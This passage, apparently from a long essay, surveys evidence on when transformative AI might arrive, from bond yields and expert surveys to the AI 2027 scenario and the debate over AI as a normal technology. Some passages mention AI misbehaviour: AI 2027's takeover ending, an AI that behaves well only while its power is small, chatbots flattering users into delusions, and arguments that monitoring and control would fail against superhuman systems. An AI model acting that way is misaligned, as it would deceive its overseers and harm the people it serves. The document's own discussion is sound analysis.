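The test is much less sensitive to small probabilities than the table suggests. For example, consider a 30-year bond when growth might jump from 2% to 30% after 20 years. The formula gives a yield of about 12.3% a year if investors are certain of the jump, 5.1% if they give it an even chance, 3.3% if they give it a 10% chance, and 3% if they rule it out. Abundance would wipe out nearly all of the bond's value to its owner, so a 10% chance of it lowers the price by slightly less than 10%, which hardly changes the yield when spread over 30 years. Low rates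 are therefore good evidence that investors don't confidently expect a singularity, but they can't show that investors consider the chance negligible.

The level of rates is also a poor guide because the formula doesn't fit ordinary times well. With these numbers it predicts 3% under normal growth, twice the actual yield at the start of 2023. Central banks, government debt and ageing populations all affect rates, so an AI effect of a few tenths of a point could easily go unnoticed.

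In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi avoided part of this problem by examining changes in American bond yields, rather than their levels, around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. If the releases had made investors expect explosive growth or extinction, long-term yields should have risen. Instead, they typically fell and stayed lower for weeks on ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected bonds and corporate bonds. Under the simple model, this means investors either lowered their expectations of growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely than before. The data did not support the alternative explanation that investors had become more uncertain about growth and were saving as a precaution.

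This is surprising, because the models were generally better than the ones they replaced. One explanation is that investors had expected even more. The study covers only a few releases, and other economic news came out in the same weeks, so it can't show with certainty that AI caused the falls. But it doesn't support the idea that bond investors were becoming convinced, with each new model, that a singularity was coming.

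Investors may be wrong. Few of them study AI closely, and those who disagree with the market have little reason to correct it. A trader who bets on higher rates may have to wait many years for others to agree, and one who expects extinction does not expect to live to spend the winnings. Such a person could borrow and spend now, but banks limit how much anyone can borrow without collateral. The market price may therefore reflect the views of large pension funds and insurers far more than those of people who think about AI.

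Another possibility is that investors do expect explosive growth but the formula is misleading, because it assumes that bond buyers will share in that growth. If most of the gains go to a few owners of AI companies, other savers may expect to be no richer, or may save more because they fear losing their wages, and that would push rates down. Bond prices are still some evidence, since anyone confident of a singularity within 20 years has to explain why investors are betting so much money against it.

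### A chart from the Dallas Fed

In June 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published an article by Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr on AI and living standards, with a chart that placed these scenarios beside an ordinary forecast. The chart shows American output per person since 1870 and extends it in several ways. One line continues the historical trend of about 1.9% a year, and another runs slightly above it because AI gives productivity a modest boost. A third rises almost vertically, representing a benign singularity in which machines end scarcity. The last drops to zero, representing human extinction.

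Wynne and Derr wrote that there was little empirical evidence for giving either extreme much weight, and they expected an outcome close to the trend. The chart is still a sign of how widely the idea had spread. Nordhaus had warned in 2017 that economists would find his account of the singularity close to science fiction. Eight years later, a regional Federal Reserve bank included both abundance and extinction on a graph of output per person, alongside the usual 1.9% growth.

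## Expert surveys, track records and the wording of forecasts

Bond prices are only indirect evidence of what investors expect from AI, but researchers have also asked people directly when machines will match humans and how dangerous that might be. People have published such forecasts since the 1950s, and some can now be checked because their dates have passed. Nearly all of these forecasts concern the approach to a singularity, which even Vinge thought people could foresee, rather than life after it.

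### The dispute over reference classes

The outside view, which Hanson used to extrapolate from earlier jumps in growth, works well on routine matters. A student can usually predict when she will finish her thesis more accurately by asking how long other students took than by adding up the steps in her own plan. But people disagree about which past cases a singularity would resemble.

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Hanson pointed out that when farming and industry sped up growth, the new methods spread, and no small group took over the world. So he expected the next jump to involve the whole economy, with many firms trading with and copying one another. Yudkowsky expected a local event, in which one AI project improves its own system and quickly leaves everyone else behind.

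Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about whether the outside view applies to self-improving AI, and neither persuaded the other. Yudkowsky argued that it works only when the same causes produce the new case and the old ones, as with student theses. Human brains hardly changed during Hanson's two transitions, to farming and to industry, but an AI that redesigns itself would change the mind doing the inventing. He thought forecasters had to reason from causes instead, which could support rough conclusions but not dates. Hanson replied that every new case differs from the old ones somehow, and that a forecaster who may set past cases aside whenever he finds a difference can justify almost anything. He therefore preferred concepts that economists had already tested on many other cases.

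Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, suggest testing a model like Hanson's by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. Suppose that the Industrial Revolution depended on Protestantism, and Protestantism on Martin Luther. The date of the Industrial Revolution would then be an accident, but Hanson's model treats it as part of a regular sequence, so anyone who accepts the model must reject one of those assumptions. They report that Hanson's model conflicted with many plausible assumptions about history, while Moore's law seemed to need little more than a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes.

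Other people choose other reference classes. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander compares AI with the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in them. AI companies' revenue has grown faster than that of computer companies at the same stage, so he gives even odds that AI will go from being able to do 90% of knowledge work to doing half of it within ten years. Critics who consider the singularity a religious belief compare it to failed prophecies.

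These comparisons help with different questions. The personal computer is a guide to how fast a technology spreads once it works, the rise of farming and industry to how much growth can change, and failed prophecies to how far to trust a confident believer. Someone could accept all three and still have no date for human-level AI. The closest thing to a reference class for that date is the set of earlier attempts to predict it.

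### Predictions of AI from 1950 to 2012

Researchers at the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Armstrong and Sotala analysed the 95 that gave a date for AI of roughly human ability. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median answer of a panel. He also had to interpret phrases such as "within thirty years".

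Armstrong and Sotala had reason to expect forecasts of human-level AI to be poor. Research on expertise shows that people judge well when a task repeats itself and they soon learn whether they were right, but nobody has had practice at predicting the first human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", or work that needs only money and effort, from insight. Studios can estimate a video game's release date fairly well, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when a famous conjecture such as the Riemann hypothesis will be proved. Anyone who derives a date for AI from the speed of computers assumes that no further insight is needed, and many of the forecasters never defended that assumption.

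The 95 predictions disagreed widely, and gaps of 50 years were common, but 34 of them placed human-level AI between 16 and 25 years after the time of writing. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed a similar pattern. A popular explanation is that such a date is close enough to make forecasters' work seem important but too distant to embarrass them during their careers. The data fit this explanation, but they would look much the same if people simply said "about 20 years" when they had little idea.

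Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes–Garreau law, which Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine named in 2007 after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. According to the law, people expect AI to arrive at the very end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the law fit the data poorly. The test doesn't rule out a looser claim, that people tend to predict AI at some point before they die. For example, a 30-year-old who expects AI in 20 years counts against the law even though he expects to live to see it.

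Armstrong and Sotala's most striking conclusion, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a spreadsheet. The column that they had apparently read as marking experts in fact marked predictions that relied on expert authority instead of a model or an argument. Kurzweil and Good therefore appear on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the error, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's actual field. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* includes his figures:

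| Forecasters | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but they do appear to differ, so a survey's result will depend on which experts the researchers ask. The correction doesn't show that any group forecasts well, and the predictions contradict one another as much as before.

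### How the question changes the answer

Some early surveys had this problem. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of the 170 respondents to a well-known survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had attended a conference on AGI, and only 29 were among the 100 most cited authors in AI. The bias can also appear as differences between conferences. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed attendees of three AI conferences in 2018. Those at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates with less uncertainty.

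Gruetzemacher and his colleagues also varied the share of paid human tasks that AI would have to be able to do. The median respondent expected AI to reach 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50 years. Both answers are reasonable because the questions differ, but readers can easily miss that difference when a newspaper reports either date as the arrival of human-level AI.

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI journals and conferences, which avoids recruiting only enthusiasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. Some estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that machines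 can do the same for every occupation. Under both definitions, respondents were to ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines.

The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but did not reach 50% for every occupation until 2116. These dates seem inconsistent, because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the same pattern in the first survey, and it has appeared in every round since.

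| Survey taken | Respondents | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and her colleagues do not know why. They suggest several possible causes:

- Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
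- Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and think of a job that machines would take over especially late.
- Respondents may associate occupations, but not tasks, with physical work.
- They may have answered the question about occupations as if it were about adoption, despite the instruction.

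The instruction about disruption is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because respondents would have to expect science to stall for most of a century. Thinking about one job that is hard to automate before answering seems more likely to matter. It gives people a concrete reason to give a late date, whereas "every task" is abstract enough to pass over quickly. An experiment that changed one feature of the question at a time could settle this.

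A second comparison from 2023 is cleaner because the event stays the same. Half the respondents estimated the chance of a milestone after a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The other half gave the number of years after which the chance would be 10%, 50% and 90%. Both methods should give points on the same probability curve, but for high-level machine intelligence the first put a 50% chance at 34 years and the second at 17. Nobody knows which method is more accurate, so Grace and her colleagues weighted them equally, and the published date of 2047 depends partly on that choice.

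The 2047 date also depends on how the analysts combined the answers. They fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three estimates and then averaged the curves, so 2047 is the year when the average probability reaches one half, not the date a typical researcher named. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement.

AI Impacts published the results of its fourth survey in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses in December 2024 and that about 10% of the recipients replied. Staff of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI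 Impacts drew its list. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published, a long time in this field.

The median chance that respondents gave to AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. The forecast dates for tasks and for occupations both became earlier in 2023 and again in 2024. A change that appears under both wordings is better evidence of what researchers think than either date, although it shows only the direction in which their views changed. Between 2016 and 2022 the gap between the two dates widened, which either date alone would not have shown.

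### Superforecasters against experts

AI researchers know the technology but may have no particular skill at forecasting. Superforecasters have a record of accurate predictions on short-term questions across many subjects, but may know less about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought 80 superforecasters together with 89 experts on catastrophic risks in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Participants could earn money for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. FRI summarized the results in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

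The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. Months of discussion, with money at stake, barely narrowed the gap.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) then tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about the risk from AI. The worried group, all of them experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. The two groups evidently disagreed less about the next few years than about what events in those years would imply for the rest of the century.

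By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and FRI scored the forecasts on them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
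| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These results are only limited evidence in favor of the people who worry about AI, because all four questions concern language models and closely related abilities, so a single unexpected burst of progress could have decided them together. The experts were also too optimistic about green technology, and by more than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. Experts in general may expect their own field to move quickly, which was correct for AI but not for hydrogen.

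The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it still did not clearly beat the trend rule. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely disasters, where such rules are hard to beat. The rules would fail badly at a singularity, which is by definition a break in the trend, so their success here is weak evidence against one.

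The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of any long-term risk. It had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose fears about the long term to trust.

### Forecasts made in 2026

FRI surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, company staff, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters every month. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the wave conducted between 20 April and 11 May 2026, which defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such AI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. In 2022, superforecasters had been more sceptical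 than experts about AI progress, though the people and the questions were not the same.

On the forecasting website Metaculus, where anyone can enter a prediction, the dates are much earlier. On 26 July 2026 the median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900). Each question has its own list of tests, and the second list includes assembling a model car from instructions. That requires some skill at robotics, which probably explains part of the four-year difference. Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

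Median forecasts for what newspapers call human-level AI therefore range from 2028 to 2098. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but much of it comes from different definitions, which include passing a list of tests, doing nine-tenths of office work, excelling in every non-physical profession and automating every job. Nobody has asked the same people about all these definitions, so their effect on the spread is hard to estimate.

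### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a month-by-month story. In it, AI takes over programming and then AI research, setting off an intelligence explosion in 2027. In one of its two endings, AI kills all humans in 2030. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that they had found no good scenarios that followed events all the way through.

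A scenario exposes hidden assumptions because its writers have to decide what happens next at every step. But the scenario as a whole is less likely than it feels. If a story has five steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all five happen is only about 33%.

The year in the title of *AI 2027* caused a good deal of confusion. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved to 2028 before publication, but 2027 was still his mode, or most likely year. The median and mode often differ when a forecast has a long tail. Suppose someone gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, and spreads the rest over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the cumulative chance first passes 50%.

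AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, in significant part because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. The press reported this as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the forecast for autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s and the forecast for superintelligence to 2034. Kokotajlo did say that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the *AI 2027* scenario. But he and Lifland complained, in a post summarised by the Longterm Wiki, that several newspapers had exaggerated the change by comparing old modes with new medians.

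The group also graded its own work in early 2026. It judged that measurable quantities had advanced in 2025 at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and that most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that rate, events that the scenario places two and a half years after publication would take nearly four years. Forecasters rarely publish such grades, and a figure below 100% suggests some honesty. Still, the group chose which quantities to include, and grading qualitative predictions is open to interpretation. The grade also covers only the scenario's early, fairly ordinary period, not the intelligence explosion that people dispute.

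Since then the dates have become earlier again. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, moved them slightly earlier, and the bibliography of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists a November update from the group titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Forecasters should revise their views when the evidence changes, but an estimate that moves several years later and then most of the way back within 20 months was never precise enough to plan around.

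### Which forecasts can be scored

A forecast can be scored when it has a deadline and a test that both sides would accept. Forecasts about benchmark results and the mathematics olympiad meet this standard. One of the boldest items in the 2023 survey by AI Impacts nearly meets it. Researchers expected to wait 27 years for AI to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Zvi Mowshowitz says in the newsletter *AI #196* (November 2026) that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems. If the proof stands, the wait was about three years. Armstrong and Sotala had used the same problem as an example of an insight whose timing nobody can predict. A strict judge could still ask whether a proof with a human partner counts as AI solving the problem.

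Forecasts of AGI are harder to score because people given the same definition can still disagree about whether it has been met. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews gave 103 researchers the same definition, a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought such a system already existed, while 52% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. FRI avoids this problem by letting one person's statement settle the question. One of its tournament questions is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The question will certainly have an answer, but it will show only whether Bostrom affirmed that AGI exists.

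Extinction forecasts are the hardest to score, partly because nobody would be left to score them if extinction happened. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of surviving to 2100 and the AI experts gave it 97%, so survival would shift the odds in the superforecasters' favour by less than 3%. Telling a 3% risk from a 0.38% risk by results alone would take hundreds of comparable cases, and there is only one. For its long-range questions, the tournament rewarded participants partly for predicting other participants' answers. That encourages careful thought but doesn't measure whether the forecasts are accurate.

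The same difficulty applies to any claim about what superhuman minds would do, unless the claim implies something people can check beforehand. The tournament's next large group of questions, due to be resolved in 2030, includes US spending on computer research and the share of people in rich countries who work. Explosive growth or mass automation should measurably affect these figures.

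## AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's adoption matters more than its capabilities, because a technology changes society only when people use it. Surveys of AI researchers mostly cover capabilities rather than adoption.

Narayanan and Kapoor count even very important technologies, such as electricity and the internet, as normal. They contrast their view with utopian and dystopian accounts that treat AI as something like a separate species that acts on its own and may be superintelligent.

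Narayanan and Kapoor offer "AI is normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription. The description is that today's AI systems are tools. The prediction is that transformative effects will take decades and that people and organisations will stay in control for the foreseeable future. The prescription is to keep treating AI as a tool and avoid drastic policies. Someone can accept the description but doubt the prediction. The prescription makes the prediction harder to test, because if a company gave an AI system too much freedom and lost control of it, Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the company had ignored their advice.

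### From a new method to a changed economy

The argument relies on diffusion theory, the study of how new tools and practices spread, which the sociologist Everett Rogers popularised in the 1960s. In a conversation on the publisher O'Reilly's website, Narayanan explained that technical advances and adoption are driven by different things. Adoption depends on how fast people change their behaviour and organisations find new business models. His slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the path from laboratory to economy into four stages.

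| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | Capable models are not yet reliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning takes time, and mistakes can be dangerous |
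| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

AI researchers have held back their field before by crowding around popular ideas, neglecting neural networks for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor point to an analysis of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas have more trouble gaining recognition in fields that publish more papers. A large increase in AI research, including research by AI, may therefore produce fewer new ideas than the number of papers suggests.

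Turning a method into a product takes longer where mistakes can do serious harm, because developers have to improve the product through real use. Developers of self-driving cars tested them in increasingly realistic conditions and used the resulting data to improve the software. This loop took more than two decades because they could expand driving on public roads only as far as safety allowed. The game-playing program AlphaZero went through a similar loop in a few hours by playing against itself.

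Early adopters of an AI product have to learn what it is good for. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. People are even more cautious about using AI for consequential decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime, and found that most relied on statistical techniques that are decades old. Newer methods are harder to check in advance. The health-records company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

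Adaptation is usually the slowest stage. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little until they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, each driving its own machine. IDEO's *Management Strategies for Normal Technologies* puts the delay between Edison's first generating station and a visible effect on productivity statistics at nearly 40 years. Some institutions hardly adapt at all. Air traffic control still uses mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it have become obvious.

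In the economists' models of growth, one task that machines can't do is enough to limit output. Narayanan and Kapoor apply much the same reasoning to institutions, so they expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. Neither a bad release nor a breakthrough should therefore make their view more or less convincing. In September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) told readers who had warmed to the view after OpenAI's disappointing GPT-5 that they might have misunderstood it.

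### Power, intelligence and control

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the argument that a superintelligent machine might overcome all these obstacles, because they find the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. No single scale of intelligence covers mice, people and machines, and they think power, the ability to change one's environment, matters more. In their view, humans owe their power mainly to tools and knowledge, and AI is another tool. They therefore think AI should be compared with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI is the more intelligent of the two.

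Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines can far outperform people at some tasks. In chess, human players are limited mainly by how much they can calculate, so a fast computer wins. In medical research, progress is often limited by knowledge that people can get only by running experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor think most tasks are unlike chess. They predicted that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

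Their case for safety is separate. Many researchers hope to prevent disasters through alignment, which means training AI systems to behave in line with human values and intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor consider alignment useful but think people can control AI without solving it. The methods in *AI as Normal Technology* include:

- auditing, in which people check a system before release and at intervals afterwards;
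- monitoring, in which they watch it at work and step in when it behaves unexpectedly;
- least privilege, a rule from computer security that a program should have only the access its task requires;
- fail-safes and circuit breakers, which put a system into a harmless state or stop it when something goes wrong.

A company could let an AI agent pay invoices from a single account, up to a daily limit that the agent cannot change. The company would not need to know whether the agent shared its values. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend using email filters and browser warnings against phishing, the use of fraudulent emails to steal passwords, because an AI model asked to write an email often lacks the information to determine whether the purpose is honest.

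"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that the market will help keep unreliable AI out of important roles. A system that often misunderstands instructions is a poor product, and AI would have to perform well on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with major ones. This safeguard works best when failures are frequent and visible. A system that behaves well on minor tasks and badly only when it has more power would pass the same tests.

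### What "normal" does not mean

Narayanan and Kapoor used the September 2025 guide to correct the impression that "normal" means mundane or predictable. Powerful technologies such as cars and social media had effects that nobody could have predicted from their design. Similarly, few people foresaw how common AI companions would become, or that chatbots could reinforce delusions by flattering their users. The widely predicted manipulation of elections had not materialised. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the social effects of AI three to five years ahead are "anyone's guess".

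Narayanan and Kapoor also see a limit to how far ahead anyone can predict, but for a more ordinary reason than Vinge, who thought foresight would fail because superhuman minds would be in charge. They compare the present to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully prepare for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers. They describe a world with much more advanced AI than today's and decline to say what comes after it.

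One objection to the label "normal technology" is that it misdescribes what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Narayanan predicts in his slides that most tasks will eventually consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it, and he compares this to the redefinition of work in the Industrial Revolution. He sums up the future of labour as "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same." The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people who lost manual work to machines could move into work that relied on thinking. It is less clear where workers would go if machines did most of the thinking too. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but they kept "normal" to contrast their view with the belief that AI is an exception to the usual patterns.

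### The case that AI is abnormal

In 2025, Scott Alexander and other writers of *AI 2027* published a detailed reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, through the AI Futures Project. The paper argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious ones. Hospitals take years to approve a tool that predicts sepsis, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. Alexander and his colleagues also doubt that companies are as careful as the normal technology view requires. In July 2025, an update to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, led it to call itself "MechaHitler" and post abuse for hours. Its owners briefly took it down and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

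The two sides cite very different figures for doctors' use of AI. Alexander and his colleagues rely on a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Both figures could be accurate if the surveys reached different doctors or asked about different uses, but neither helps much in judging how far AI has changed medicine.

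Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster. It also makes AI feel more sudden than the early internet, when people had years to get used to the idea before they could afford a connection.

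The reply from the *AI 2027* side is stronger about the AI companies themselves. An intelligence explosion would begin in these companies, where the usual obstacles to diffusion are weakest because the staff are expert users and few regulations apply. The surge in AI use among OpenAI's researchers fits this argument. Alexander and his colleagues add that a superintelligence could then help remove the obstacles elsewhere, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a better technical design can't overcome bottlenecks outside the system. That is plausible for a clinical trial, which takes as long as the patients take to respond, but less convincing when the bottleneck is persuading people.

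Alexander and his colleagues also question the speed limit on learning from the real world. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of occasional practice, so two decades cannot be the minimum time for learning the skill. They attribute the difference to data efficiency, the amount a learner gains from each example, and see no reason why AI should not improve at it. A reader objected in the comments that people may learn such skills quickly because evolution has given them most of the abilities they need, such as balance. If so, machines might need more than better algorithms to catch up, though the example still shows that fast learning is possible.

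Critics compare Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about superintelligence to a proof that no machine can be larger than a human. Size, like intelligence, is hard to define, since a snake may be longer than a person but much thinner, yet a jumbo jet is clearly bigger than a person. The critics also see no reason to think that today's best teams have reached the limits of forecasting, because people with better methods have repeatedly beaten earlier champions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this misses their point. They expect people to keep improving as their tools, including AI, improve, and so to keep up with AI working alone.

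*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) uses the history of chess to challenge that reply. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted games in which a human and a computer play as a team, and for years such teams beat the strongest computers. From about 2013 the human partner no longer helped. Comparing AI with people who use AI is no longer useful at that point, because a person who adds nothing gets credit for the machine's play. The essay also cites protein structure prediction, where the program AlphaFold raised accuracy from about 40% to about 90%, as a task at which humans had reached the limit of their ability but better results were still possible.

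The same essay treats the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already failing. It cites Forecasting Research Institute results in which language models had overtaken the median member of the public but were still about 20% behind superforecasters, with parity projected for mid-2027. These results seriously challenge the forecasting prediction, but it concerned trained teams, and the last part of the gap may be the hardest to close. Its evidence on persuasion includes an experiment in which GPT-4 usually beat people in debates when it had personal information about them. The experiment doesn't settle the narrower prediction about getting people to act against their own interests, which is harder than changing their minds in a debate.

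Alexander and his colleagues think control methods such as auditing and monitoring suit systems of roughly human ability but would fail against much more capable ones. Strong passwords stop ordinary criminals, but a state intelligence agency that badly wants someone's data will find another way to get it. Spy services therefore care a great deal about their own agents' loyalty, however good their computer security is. This is a good reason to want alignment as well as control if superhuman systems arrive, though it has less force for someone who doubts that they will.

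The last major dispute is over what to do about that doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning its true probability might be zero. They compare it to an asteroid with an estimated 2% chance of hitting Earth, where further measurements can rule out a collision. They do not put nuclear war in this category. Alexander and his colleagues respond that an unknown fact, such as a leader's secret plans, could settle the question of nuclear war too. They add that in early 2020 some people dismissed warnings of a covid pandemic because the warnings relied on unproven assumptions. This example shows that speculative risks can be real, but it can't show how often they are, since it is a single case chosen in hindsight.

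### What both sides agree on

In July 2025, members of both camps spent part of a two-day workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and to their surprise found none. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then brought them together to write a statement, which they published that November. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, define "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. Their 11 points of agreement include these:

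- Until strong AGI arrives, AI will behave like a normal technology. It will spread gradually, and people whose tasks it takes over will probably be able to move to others.
- If someone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade, the result will not be normal at all.
- By 2027 or 2028, AI may match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks, but at the end of 2029 it may still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website.
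- AI will matter at least as much as the internet.
- Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and keep current ones from controlling critical systems on their own.
- Developers should disclose their safety measures and let independent auditors evaluate their systems.
- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good, but a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

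The first two points narrow the dispute to whether strong AGI is coming soon, which both sides say depends on how it could arise. *AI 2027* argues that a company could build it by automating its own research. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would require long experience of the real world, which a laboratory cannot speed up. They also expect that for at least 50 years there will be many jobs at which people outperform the best AI.

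### The evidence of 2026

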